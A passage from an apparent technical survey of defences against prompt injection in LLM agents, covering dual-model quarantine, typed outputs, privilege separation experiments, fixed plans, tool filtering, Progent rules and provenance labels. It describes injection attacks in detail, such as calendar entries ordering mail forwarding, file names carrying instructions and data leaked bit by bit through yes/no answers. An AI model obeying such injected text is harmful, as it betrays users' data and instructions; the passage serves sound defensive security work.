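| Checking eligibility | Code | It compares dates and decides who may have a refund |
| Setting the amount | Code for full refunds and delivery fees, a person for partial refunds | The order record holds the price, but no record holds the value of a scratch |
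| Paying | Code, once per order and only to the card that paid | The shop can't easily get the money back |
| Writing the reply | Model for the wording, code for the amount and date | Code can copy the figures exactly |

Suppose the customer's message contains an instruction to classify everything as damaged. If the attack works, the customer gets at most the price of the item, and only if the order is recent and the shop hasn't refunded it already. The customer could have got the same refund by lying about the lid. If an attacker can do no better against the model than against a web form on which the customer picks "damaged" from a menu, the model has not made the shop less secure. The shop still needs to deal with dishonest customers, perhaps by limiting refunds per account.

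The comparison also shows how to read the principle of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. Read literally, the principle would forbid any refund agent, because such an agent is meant to make payments in response to customers' complaints. Yet they accept the same kind of influence in one of their own examples, where a separate model decides whether each of a user's files is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file marked as an invoice, but could have achieved the same result by supplying a real one.

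Partial refunds are harder, and fixed rules handle them worse than judgement does. Suppose a £400 table arrives with a scratch and the customer would rather keep it for a lower price. A rule that gives 20% off for any cosmetic damage pays too much for a scratch underneath and too little for one across the top. A model that looks at the photograph would probably set a fairer amount. But the photograph and the complaint are both untrusted, the payment is hard to undo, and checking the amount takes about as long as setting it, so the report's table assigns this subtask to a person. If the shop gets too many such cases, the model could choose between 10%, 20% and 30%, with anything larger going to a person. An attacker who turned a deserved 10% into 30% would gain £80.

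Writing the reply also carries a risk, because a customer could try to make the model promise a larger refund or insult the shop. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar problem with a chatbot that quotes car prices, where a customer writes a message intended to get a large discount. Their solution is to remove the message from the context window before the model writes the reply. The refund model would then receive only the item, the category and the decision. Most shops could probably accept a reply that apologises for the cracked lid but doesn't mention that the kettle was meant as a wedding present.

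### Leaflets, symptoms and files

Some jobs in the case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are harder to divide, such as a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from their official leaflets. Regulators control the leaflets closely, so the only untrusted text is the user's question. The chatbot has no private data to steal and can't change anything, so neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two restricts it.

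The chatbot can still do harm with words. In some countries the law may forbid it to mention competitors, use brand names or give any information that isn't in the leaflet. If someone who takes the antidepressant sertraline asks whether paracetamol is safe for a headache, even advice to see a doctor might break the rules. Wrong answers are worse, so the chatbot must not say there is no chance of nausea if the leaflet mentions a slight one.

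The proposed design doesn't let the model write the answer. The model finds the relevant passages in the leaflet, and the chatbot displays them verbatim. Code can easily check that a passage comes from the leaflet, but not that the model has found every passage that matters. The model could leave out the warnings about who should not take the medicine, either by mistake or because a user persuaded it to. A designer could reduce this risk by having code always display those warnings. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also suggest a friendlier version, in which the model summarises the chosen passages without seeing the question. But the model could still change "slight chance" to "no" in its summary, so displaying the exact words seems better for medicines.

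Another chatbot passes a patient's description of symptoms to a medical database or, if that yields nothing suitable, to a doctor. It then explains the diagnosis to the patient. The safest version turns the description into a form with no free text, so it cannot carry an injected instruction. But if a patient has an unusual pain, the form may have no box for the detail the doctor needs. The designer could let the doctor read the patient's original words while keeping them from the model that explains the diagnosis.

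The file assistant is the clearest case where fixed rules do worse than a model. A user might ask it to find all the tax-related PDFs on a computer and move them to a folder called Taxes. An attacker may control the name or contents of some files. In the simplest design, the model can type any command the user could. It might delete files by accident, or run an attacker's program because of instructions in a document. Asking the user to confirm each command helps little, since most users can't tell a harmless command from a dangerous one.

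At the other extreme, the developer could write a fixed set of commands and have the model choose between them without seeing any files. Instructions hidden in files then can't affect the model, but the assistant loses most of its ability to recognise a tax document, which is what the user wanted a model for. The furniture shop's chatbot has a similar problem if it accepts only requests that resemble those on an approved list, because it will turn away honest customers whose requests the developers didn't foresee.

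A middle option is to let the model see the files but limit it beforehand to the commands for finding and moving them. The model could still use those two commands to find confidential files and move them to a public network drive, because it chooses the files and the destination.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer to have a separate run of the model read each file and output only "yes" or "no" for whether it concerns tax. The software that moves the files never passes their contents to the model that planned the job. At worst, a malicious file ends up in the wrong folder. The user can undo that if the assistant keeps a record of what it moved and other people can't read the Taxes folder.

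This division works because the user's request can be answered one file at a time. If the user instead asks which of several contracts contradict one another, the model has to read them together, and a malicious contract can affect what it reports about the rest.

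## Quarantine: separating the model that reads from the model that acts

The file assistant resists attack because the model that reads a file can't move it, and the software that moves files acts only on a "yes" or "no". Willison (2023) had already proposed a general version of this division in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, for assistants that handle any request. The model with tools never reads untrusted content, which goes instead to a second model that has no tools.

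### Two models and an orchestrator

The planning model, which Willison calls the privileged model, receives the user's request and chooses the actions. The quarantined model processes any text a stranger could have written, and the designer assumes it may misbehave at any time. The orchestrator runs both models, makes the tool calls and stores the results in variables with names such as $VAR1. The planning model can use a variable's name in a tool call but never reads the variable's contents.

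The request to "send today's schedule to my boss John" would run like this:

1. The orchestrator gives the planning model the request and the tool descriptions.
2. The planning model outputs a call to fetch today's calendar. The orchestrator stores the entries as $VAR1 and adds only that name to the planning model's context window.
3. The planning model outputs a request for the quarantined model to summarise the meetings in $VAR1. The orchestrator replaces the name with the calendar text, runs the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
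4. The planning model outputs a search for John in the user's contacts, which it may read because only the user can edit them.
5. The planning model outputs a call to the email tool, with John's address and with $VAR2 as the body. The orchestrator inserts the summary and sends the email.

The stranger's calendar entry, with its instruction to forward a month of messages, is inside $VAR1. The quarantined model reads it in step 3 and may try to follow the instruction, but it can't search the mailbox or send anything. Its output goes into $VAR2, which the planning model can't read, so the planning model chooses the same actions as it would without the malicious entry. This is true no matter how susceptible the quarantined model is to such instructions.

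In an ordinary agent, an injected instruction stays in the context window for the rest of the task. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on undefended agents in AgentDojo, a widely used set of test tasks. In four-step tasks, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the injection arrived in the first step, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and never in the fourth. Part of the drop may simply be because a later injection has fewer remaining steps to influence.

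The quarantine also has to cover the quarantined model's output. If a second run translates the summary into French, the translation may still contain the attack, so it too stays in a variable.

The drawback is that the planning model can't act on what it can't read. In Willison's example, a user wants a to-do list updated with the action items from Julia's latest email. The pattern can do this, because the quarantined model can extract the items and the orchestrator can copy them into the list. It can't carry out the items, because the planning model would have to read them to choose the actions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of strict separation. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case and found that a programming agent fixed none of 232 software bugs when it couldn't read the bug reports or receive any message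 about them.

### Answers that code can check

Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, such as "billing", code can check that the output exactly matches a category and then pass it to the planning model, because an exact match can't contain an added instruction.

The file assistant uses this exception once per file. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the arrangement map-reduce, after a method of spreading a large computation over many machines. In the map step, separate runs read the files, and the reduce step combines their outputs. Code can combine them, preferably by a method that one false input can't distort much. A model with tools can also do it, provided code has checked that each output is in a fixed format, such as a number.

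*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping agent that combines the quarantined model's outputs in a way that can limit an attack. The model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance, and the agent uses the median of each. If nine reviews score 9 and a hijacked one scores 0, the mean falls to 8.1 but the median stays at 9. An attacker who writes most of the reviews can still move the median, just as they could mislead a human shopper.

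These patterns trust the user's request, which is a mistake if the user is the attacker or has pasted in text from an attacker's website. Context minimisation partly addresses this by deleting text from the context window once the model has extracted what it needs. In the car-price chatbot described by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the model turns the customer's message into a database query for current offers, and the software then deletes the message. The message can still influence the query, so the designer must ensure that every query the model can produce is harmless.

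### How much an attacker can fit through

A short list of permitted answers gives an attacker few options. A choice among N possible outputs carries at most log₂ N bits of information. A 30-character name drawn from 63 symbols (upper- and lower-case letters, digits and the underscore) carries up to 30 × log₂ 63, or about 179 bits.

| What the planning model may read | Most it can carry | What a hijacked reader can still do |
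|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | Give the wrong answer, such as "no" when asked whether the bank's fraud warning is urgent |
| One of eight categories | 3 bits | Pick the most damaging category, such as the one that triggers an automatic refund |
| A 30-character name | About 179 bits | Spell out "forward_all_mail_to_eve_at_xyz", or copy a 16-digit card number, which needs about 53 bits |
| Free text | No fixed limit | Write a full injection, or quote everything it has read |

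The name is the easiest of these to mistake for harmless data. A language model can read underscores as spaces, so a file name or username can contain an instruction even after code has confirmed that it has no spaces or punctuation.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that ranks a yes-or-no value below a choice from a list, and a choice from a list below free text. A policy can then let a yes-or-no answer about an untrusted email influence an important action, while refusing free text from the same email.

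The limit applies to each answer separately. *L3M* (2026), which presents software for running agents, describes a reader that answers "yes", "no" or "unclear" when asked whether a bug report concerns a certain component. The software treats a failure, a timeout or any other output as "unclear", so each call gives the report's author at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of influence, assuming the timing of the answer reveals nothing more. Information accumulates across answers, as it did when Claude spelled out a user's name by following links. Fifty-four yes-or-no answers are enough to convey a card number if an outsider can observe what the agent does after each one.

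The number of bits in an output doesn't measure the stakes, either. One bit can decide whether a loan is approved, and as *L3M* puts it, "a wrong no is still wrong". Numbers need particular care, because an attacker who can't fit an instruction into an amount can still change a £35 refund to £35,000. A long enough list of numbers could also encode a sentence for the planning model to decode, so Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists.

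### Typed answers in practice

Jacob and colleagues let four types of data reach the planning model: whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a list that the designer has vetted. Besides the shopping agent, they built one that arranges meetings by email and one that fixes bugs. In the meeting agent, the quarantined model turns the other person's emails into a list of time slots. In the bug-fixing agent, it picks the type of fault from a fixed list, identifies the suspect files by number and gives the lines to look at. Another model, which hasn't read the bug report, writes three possible repair plans, and a quarantined judge picks one by its number.

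| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, typed answers | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, typed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Arranging meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The design explains the scores of zero, since no free text from the attacker reaches the model that acts. Without that explanation, the zeros would be unimpressive, because the attacks were fixed pieces of text. The zeros also don't cover deception, which Jacob and colleagues exclude from their definition of prompt injection. A false bug report, for example, can still send the agent to the wrong lines of code. The bug fixer lost about a third of its successes, which they attribute to the value of the explanations that people write in bug reports. They also needed considerable testing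 to find a workable format for its answers.

A designer doesn't have to fix every question beforehand. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replace the reviews, comments and advertisements on a web page with labelled placeholders before the planning model sees the page. The planning model can then ask the quarantined model any question about a placeholder, as long as it restricts the answer to yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. On ten websites built for the test, agents completed as many tasks as they did with the whole page visible, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. If a task needs free text, the agent can ask the user to approve the extracted words. The security guarantee holds only if the untrusted parts of each page are labelled correctly and the site owner is honest.

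Hu and colleagues let a model that has read the bug report send a free-text hint of up to 100 characters at each step to the model that edits the code. With these hints the agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, compared with 61.2% for an undefended agent and none for an agent that received no messages. The typed agent of Jacob and colleagues fixed 45.0% with the same underlying model on a similar selection of bugs, so short free-text hints seem to help considerably.

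The hints are also useful to an attacker. A hundred keyboard characters can carry about 657 bits, more than enough for an instruction, so the design relies on the acting model and an injection detector to resist short attacks. Hu and colleagues tested this by optimising malicious hints and planting an instruction in the bug report telling the reading model to copy them. In a separate test of that instruction, the reading model copied the hints every time. Over whole tasks, the acting model carried out the attack in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7%. That rate is low for a tailored attack, but it is an empirical result, and a better attack could succeed more often.

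### The OpenClaw experiment

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, measured how much of the protection comes from separating the models and how much from restricting the messages between them. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for agents with many tools. The attacks came from a Microsoft challenge whose entrants wrote emails designed to make an assistant send unauthorised messages. Cheng and Tsao tested a single OpenClaw agent running gpt-5-mini against 22,899 different emails that had succeeded in the challenge's first phase. The agent resisted 97.2% of them, and the 649 that succeeded became the test set.

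Isolation split the agent into a reader, which could see the emails but could only store a summary, and an actor, which could send email but saw only the summary. Structured messaging required the summary to be in JSON, a standard data format, with separate fields for the sender, subject, summary and action items. With structured messages but a single agent, 92 of the 649 attacks succeeded (14.18%). With isolation alone, two succeeded (0.31%), and with both, none did.

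Isolation clearly accounted for most of the protection against these emails. Wen and colleagues got a similar result with different software and tests, where 2.19% of attacks succeeded against isolation without further checks. But the OpenClaw design breaks Willison's rule, because the actor reads text that the reader wrote. In the combined set-up, injected content reached 63.7% of the summaries. A filter looked for suspicious summaries but let them all through so that the experiment could count them. The zero success rate therefore depends on how one model reacted to those summaries, and the JSON format doesn't guarantee it.

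The choice of attacks matters even more. The entrants wrote their emails before this defence existed, for an assistant that would read them directly, and Cheng and Tsao tested no attack designed to survive being summarised for a second model. An attacker who knew about the actor could tell the reader to write an instruction in the "action items" field, and the experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that a reader can copy such instructions quite readily. The comparison between the two defences may also overstate the benefit of isolation, since the set-up with structured messages alone still used the kind of single agent that the entrants were targeting.

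Selection also exaggerates the improvement because a model's output varies from run to run. Some emails that beat the single agent once would probably have failed on a second try, even without a defence. No one tried the other 22,250 emails on the divided agent, and a few of those might have worked. The experiment gives good reason to separate the reader from the actor, but it doesn't show how often a determined attacker would get through.

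### "Pretty bad"

Willison described his own proposal as "pretty bad". It makes an assistant much more complicated to build and less pleasant to use. The complexity also threatens security, because a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planning model undoes the work of keeping it out. A developer could make that mistake without noticing by adding a feature that quotes an email's subject line in an error message.

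Willison also worried that the quarantined model's output could trick the user. An attacker could make a summary include a block of scrambled characters, with a promise that pasting them into a website will produce a funny picture of a monkey. The characters would encode the user's private data. Blocking links and images in the summary doesn't prevent this, since the user does the copying. Willison normally distrusts using models to detect attacks, but he thought a model that warned users about such requests might be worthwhile, because a false alarm would do little harm.

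In April 2025 he added a note that researchers at Google DeepMind had found a flaw in the pattern. The quarantine protects the choice of actions but not the values that go into them. In the schedule example, the stranger's entry can make the quarantined model write that the budget meeting has moved, or that John should approve an invoice. The orchestrator then sends that text to the right person from the user's own account, as planned. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that the text could contain a new injection aimed at the recipient's assistant. Their code-then-execute design, in which the planning model writes all the steps as a program beforehand, has the same weakness.

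The damage is worse if a variable determines where something goes. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a report to the address given in a client's latest email. The quarantined model finds the address, and the orchestrator puts it into the email call. If the email contains an injection, the address may be the attacker's, and the planning model can't detect this because it isn't shown the address.

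Private data can also escape through the body of an email. To draft a reply to a stranger, the planning model might give the quarantined model both the stranger's email and the user's notes. If the quarantined model is hijacked, it can copy the notes into the reply, which the orchestrator then sends to the stranger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an exact test for such leaks, which compares the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but uses a model that never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is secure if, for anything an attacker can learn from it, some input would make the imaginary agent reveal the same thing.

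By this test, an assistant that sends the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting is secure even if a stranger gets the calendar by injection, because an honest request would also have produced it. The assistant fails if the stranger can also get a password reset code. In Dongol's version of the dual-model pattern, the attacker chooses the quarantined model's answer, which can draw on every secret in the query. The designer can therefore prevent some leaks by never giving the quarantined model a secret and a stranger's text in the same run, but a reply that must draw on both needs another safeguard.

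Another remedy is to restrict where each value may go. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that code should release a checked value to only one named field, so the same words might be acceptable in a comment but not in a field that records an approval. CaMeL, the Google DeepMind researchers' system, fixes much of the flaw by attaching rules to each value about how it may be used.

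Such rules can keep the schedule from going to the wrong person, but they can't make it accurate. For accuracy, the designer would do better to remove the quarantined model from this task and have code copy the time and title of each calendar entry into the email. The stranger's invitation can then introduce false information only in its own entry.

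## Fixing the steps and the tools in advance

The quarantine stops a stranger's text from changing which actions the planning model chooses, because that model never reads the text. A designer can get the same protection by fixing the actions before any untrusted content arrives. Both approaches give an agent control-flow integrity, meaning that its actions and their order depend only on the trusted request. The values passed into those actions, such as the text of an email, can still depend on what a stranger wrote.

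The term comes from a 2005 paper by Martín Abadi and colleagues about ordinary programs. Attackers had learned to corrupt a program's memory so that it jumped to instructions they chose. Abadi's group proposed working out every legitimate jump beforehand and blocking all others.

In one of AgentDojo's test attacks, the user wants to pay a bill that contains an instruction to pay the attacker a fixed sum as well. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) explains that an agent that obeys the instruction pays twice, first the attacker and then the bill, while an agent following a fixed plan with one payment command pays at most once. If the plan takes the account number from the bill, the attacker may still be able to redirect that payment.

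### Workflows and agents

The model has the least choice when a developer sets the steps in advance. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) calls such a system a workflow, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths". In an agent, the model directs its own process and use of tools. The online shop's refund system is a workflow because code always checks eligibility before issuing a refund, and no complaint can change that sequence.

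The word "workflow" covers designs that give the model very different amounts of discretion. In a design called routing, a model classifies each input and code sends it down one of several paths. A stranger's message can influence which path runs, but not what the path contains. Anthropic also uses the word for a design in which a central model divides the task into subtasks as it goes and hands them to other models. If that central model reads untrusted content, the system doesn't have control-flow integrity, even though it is called a workflow.

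Anthropic advises developers to use the simplest design that works, and to reserve agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the steps. In *Building an internal agent*, an engineer at Imprint writes that they were at first certain a model with tools could handle arbitrarily complex workflows. The engineer still believes this is possible, but found that ordinary software solved some problems far more simply, cheaply and quickly, so the company's system now supports both approaches.

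### Choosing from a menu

In an action selector, the model only matches the user's request to actions that a developer has prepared. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare it to a switch statement, which in programming runs different code depending on a value. The model never sees the results of an action, so they cannot influence it.

For the schedule request, the developer might have prepared an action that emails one day's meetings to one contact. The model outputs the action's name with "today" and "John" in the blanks. Code then reads the calendar, copies the times and titles into an email and looks up John's address. No model reads the stranger's entry. But the assistant can do only what the developer foresaw, so it couldn't send John just the meetings about the budget if the user asked.

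### Plans and programs

Plan-then-execute lets the model write its own list of actions, as long as it finishes the list before reading anything untrusted. For the schedule request, the list has one call to read today's calendar and one to send John an email whose body is still blank. The model sees the calendar entries when it writes the body, but the orchestrator only makes calls that are on the list, so the stranger's instruction to search the mailbox fails.

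The protection depends on what the plan leaves for the model to fill in later. Suppose the user asks the assistant to answer an email with information from other recent messages. The plan has to include a search of the mailbox, and the model can't write the search terms until it has read the email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that hidden text in such an email could make the assistant look up something confidential and put it in the reply, even though every action would be on the approved list.

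A simple list also can't handle "notify my regular collaborators that I will be away next week", because the model doesn't yet know how many people that is. Code-then-execute solves this by having the model write a program, which can contain loops and conditions. The program can also pass text to a model that has no tools. A version for the schedule request, adapted from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, needs three lines:

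```
entries = calendar.read("today")
summary = model("List these meetings with their times", entries)
email.send("john.doe@company.com", summary)
```

A model reads the stranger's entry only in the second line. That model can't search the mailbox, and the third line sends one email to John whatever the calendar contains. But the entry can still change the email's text, as it can under quarantine, for instance by getting the model to write in its summary that the budget meeting is cancelled.

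The program is complete before it touches any data, whereas an agent picks each action as it goes. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that engineers can therefore use standard methods to trace the program's control flow and data flow, which partly answers their own complaint that an agent has no finished program to inspect. Tracing works if each tool is a meaningful action, such as "send an email". Engineers would learn very little from a program made of mouse clicks at screen positions.

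Conditional steps in the program weaken the guarantee. Suppose the user wants urgent mail forwarded to an assistant, and the program forwards every message that a quarantined model marks "urgent". A stranger can trigger the forwarding by getting the model to output that word, so the actions no longer depend only on the trusted request. The agent still never leaves the paths written in the program, which is a weaker guarantee, close to the one Abadi and colleagues offered. That may be enough if someone has checked what each path does.

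The planning model must also read nothing hostile while it plans, and it reads tool descriptions as well as the user's request. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) studies attacks in which one tool's description leads the model to add harmful calls to other tools, and proposes isolated planning as a defence. A developer who installs tools written by strangers can't assume that a plan is safe just because the model made it before opening the user's mail. Plans made in advance also work poorly for tasks whose later steps depend on what the agent finds in earlier ones.

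### Limiting the tools instead of the steps

When a designer can't fix the steps in advance, they can still limit the tools. The simplest method is a tool filter. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and chooses the tools the task needs, and the orchestrator removes the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails then has no tool for sending them, so no email it reads can make it forward the inbox.

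This simple method works surprisingly well. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports that 6.5% of attacks succeeded against an agent with a tool filter. The agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks, about the same as the 67.1% it completed without a defence. With a classifier that looked for injections instead, 7.9% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 42.1% of ordinary tasks.

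The filter's weakness is that it either removes a tool or leaves it fully usable. If the task requires one email to John, the agent keeps a tool that can email anyone. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Progent* that this reduced both the agent's security and the number of tasks it completed. The drop in completed tasks appeared in their test but not in the other, so it may depend on how well the chosen model predicts which tools a task will need.

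The set of tools can also change during the task. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* describes a "fence", which removes every tool that an injection could make the agent call. The removal happens by the time the agent first reads untrusted content, and in the stricter version the tools come back only in a new session. A fence suits an assistant that can send its messages before it reads any untrusted content. With a fence, an assistant can't reply to an email it has read unless there is an exception, such as the user approving one exact call.

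Iyer and Suresh Babu instead start with few tools and add others as the task requires them, a method they call risk-aware causal gating. The developer lists what each tool needs before it can run, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. Sending an email, for example, requires a confirmed recipient. At each step, software finds the best route from the current state to the goal and shows the model only the next tool on that route. If that tool is risky and the authorisation is missing, the software shows a tool that can obtain it, such as one that requests confirmation of the recipient.

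The software chooses the route with the lowest score, which is the number of steps plus λ times the total risk. Risk uses the same 0, 1 and 4 points as the weighted attack surface. With λ set to 2, one irreversible action adds 8 to the score, so the software chooses a harmless route instead if it is at most seven steps longer. With λ at 0.5, it sometimes chose a risky shortcut and then withheld the tool because nobody had authorised it, and 11% of tasks failed.

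Iyer and Suresh Babu tested the method on 80 tasks in which an unauthorised tool looked tempting, with three wordings of an injection for each task. They used a scripted agent that always obeyed the injection if the tool was available.

| Tools shown to the agent | Risky tools visible at each step, on average | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's keywords | 2.66 | 100% |
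| Those that could run at that point | 1.51 | 75% |
| The next one on the shortest route | 0.20 | 25% |
| The same, with risk and authorisation checked (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0% |

Seven real models gave the same 25% and 0% in the last two set-ups, but the design of the test explains both figures. The 0% follows because an agent can't call a tool that the software doesn't offer, and the 25% because Iyer and Suresh Babu built a risky shortcut into 20 of the 80 tasks. When they let the attacks forge an authorisation, the success rate with gating went back up to 25%. They wrote the tasks and attacks themselves and have not yet tried the method on an independent benchmark.

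### Rules for every call

Causal gating doesn't check which address the model puts in an authorised email. Progent checks the inputs to each call as well as the tool's name. A rule consists of the word "allow" or "forbid", the name of a tool, conditions on its inputs and a fallback for calls that the software blocks. One for the schedule request might be:

```
allow send_email
  when { to == "john.doe@company.com" and attachments.length == 0 }
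  fallback return "This task may only email John, without attachments."
```

Code checks every call against the rules before the call takes effect. It applies the "forbid" rules first and then the "allow" rules, and blocks anything that no rule allows. If the stranger's entry makes the model output a call that sends mail to another address, the first condition is false and the code blocks the call. By default, the agent gets an error message and can carry on with the schedule. The developer can also have the software stop the agent or ask the user. A company can add permanent rules that the rules for a single task can't override.

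Each check covers only one call, so this rule would let the agent send John the same email fifty times. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* lists a "call budget", a cap on the number of calls to a tool, which would prevent that. The three-line program needs no budget because it has only one command that sends mail.

Writing rules by hand for every request would often take longer than doing the task. In Progent, a model drafts them from the list of tools and the user's request, before it has seen anything untrusted. The agent may later need more than the first draft allows. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the agent also needs permission to read those emails and post a message. One of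 them contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, and a model deceived by it might propose a rule allowing that too.

Progent checks proposed rules with a solver, a program that can determine whether any possible call would satisfy the new rules but not the old ones, so it doesn't rely on a model to tell these two proposals apart. New rules take effect automatically only if they allow no calls that the old rules blocked. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen beforehand. In one set of tests, about 6% of changes needed approval. An injection therefore can't widen the agent's permissions without approval, but a user who approves Alice's request and then the attacker's loses that protection.

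On AgentDojo, the first draft cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%, and later changes brought it to 1.0%. The enforcement is exact, but the rules may be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes writing them by hand as error-prone, and Narisetty and colleagues note that a policy written by a model is harder to verify. Even a correct rule may still allow some attacks. The rule above doesn't restrict the email's body, so a stranger can still cancel John's budget meeting. Shi and colleagues also leave out attacks that use only permitted calls, such as text that makes a shopping agent prefer the attacker's product.

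### A program with no model left in it

For a job that repeats, a model can write a program once, and after a person reviews and approves it, the program can run from then on without a model. If John should get the schedule every morning, about ten lines of code could copy the meetings into an email, and there would be no model to follow instructions in a stranger's invitation.

*Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026) applies this to data analysis. In its example, a user has a table of 10,000 reports of aircraft striking birds and other animals, and wants to know which five species cost the most. The model receives a description of the table that is about 300 times smaller than the table itself. It contains the column names, the ranges of the numbers and some sample values, but no complete rows. The model returns a short program that adds up the costs for each species. The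 user's computer runs the program in an isolated part of the browser, ranks Canada geese first at $15.4 million, and stores the program for next year's reports.

A user who reads the program can see, for instance, that it counts a missing cost as zero. But Pawlak and colleagues also intend the method for people who can't program, and those users can judge only whether the answer looks right. The design would be easier to review if the model instead filled in a form (group by species, add up the cost, show the top five) and trusted code carried it out. In line with the rule of least power, the form can express fewer analyses than a program, but its effects are much easier to work out.

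Stored programs can also go wrong later without anyone noticing. The software stops if next year's file has a different name for the cost column, but if the file gives costs in thousands of dollars, the program runs normally and its totals are wrong by a factor of a thousand. A model that read the file each year might notice the new units, though it might also make another mistake.

In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have a model write functions of 20 to 50 lines that fit into tested templates. Software then scans the functions for security flaws, checks their syntax, runs them and compares their output with known correct answers. On 400 tasks that required calling the right function with the right inputs, 384 of the programs passed. The other 16 ran without an error but gave wrong results, and only the comparison with correct answers caught them. A company automating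 a new process would have to prepare its own correct answers. The security scan missed 5 of 20 samples of vulnerable code, so human review still seems worthwhile.

Programs without a model do badly on messy text. On a set of 5,680 scanned invoices, fixed patterns correctly extracted only 20.3% of key details, such as the date and total. A model that read each invoice correctly extracted 80.0%, as did a hybrid in which fixed code controlled the process and called the model only to extract the details. Trooskens and colleagues recommend the hybrid for most business processes and reserve agents for tasks whose steps aren't known in advance.

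They sketch one such hybrid for an insurer deciding whether to pay for a drug. A model extracts facts from the patient's notes, including the diagnosis and body mass index, and code applies the insurer's criteria. If the extracted blood-sugar reading is impossible, the code passes the case to a person. The code can't detect a plausible but false diagnosis, so the insurer still depends on the model to get the most important fact right.

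### Fifty steps at 99%

Using code instead of a model for some steps can also make a system more reliable when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a task has fifty steps, a model gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all fifty steps succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If code does forty of the steps without error, leaving ten to the model, the chance rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

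These assumptions rarely hold exactly, and the gain depends heavily on them. Each row after the first changes one of them.

| Assumption | Model does all 50 steps | Code does 40 of them |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes, flawless code | 61% | 90% |
| If one of the model's steps fails, they all do | 99% | 99% |
| No two mistakes ever happen in the same run | 50% | 90% |
| The agent notices and repairs 80% of its mistakes | 90% | 98% |
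| The model gets the 40 steps that code could do right 99.9% of the time | 87% | 90% |
| Code gets each step right 99.9% of the time | 61% | 87% |

Real mistakes tend to cluster, because a model that misunderstands the request will get many steps wrong at once, so the first row understates how well the model does. The least realistic assumption is probably that all steps are equally difficult. A good model already gets right most of the steps that code can do exactly, such as comparing dates or adding up a bill, and in that case code adds only three percentage points.

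An agent's ability to recover from mistakes matters as much as how the work is divided between the model and code. Anthropic warns that an agent's errors can compound, but also describes agents checking the real result of each action. An agent that repairs 80% of its mistakes does as well over fifty steps as an otherwise identical agent that repairs none does over ten. Fixing the steps in advance can remove this advantage. If a search for "John" finds nobody, an agent can try "Jonathan", while a program stops unless its programmer anticipated the problem. A designer who moves forty of the fifty steps into code may therefore make the ten left to the model less reliable.

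Code has bugs too, but they are easier to find and permanently fix than a model's mistakes because the same input produces the same error every time. Trooskens and colleagues found that their programs always gave the same output for the same input, while a model set to vary as little as possible gave the same output 95% of the time.

The calculation covers chance mistakes but not attacks. If one of the ten remaining steps is a model's summary of the calendar, the stranger will target that step.

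## Labels and capabilities: deciding what each value may be used for

A fixed plan can take exactly the right actions with the wrong data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The planning model might write this program:

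```
email = get_last_email()
address = model("Find Bob's email address", email)
send_email(address, "Remember our meeting tomorrow")
```

A stranger who wrote that email could redirect the message to their own address, as with the report for the client. Allowing mail only to a named address doesn't help, because nobody knows Bob's address when the task starts.

The orchestrator can close this gap by labeling each value with where it came from. It can then treat an address from a stranger's email differently from one in the user's contacts.

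### Two kinds of label

An integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced a value. The simplest scheme has two such labels, trusted and untrusted. A confidentiality label records who may see the value. It can be "public" or "secret", or it can list the permitted readers.

When a program combines values, the result takes the most restrictive label of each kind. It is untrusted if any input was untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

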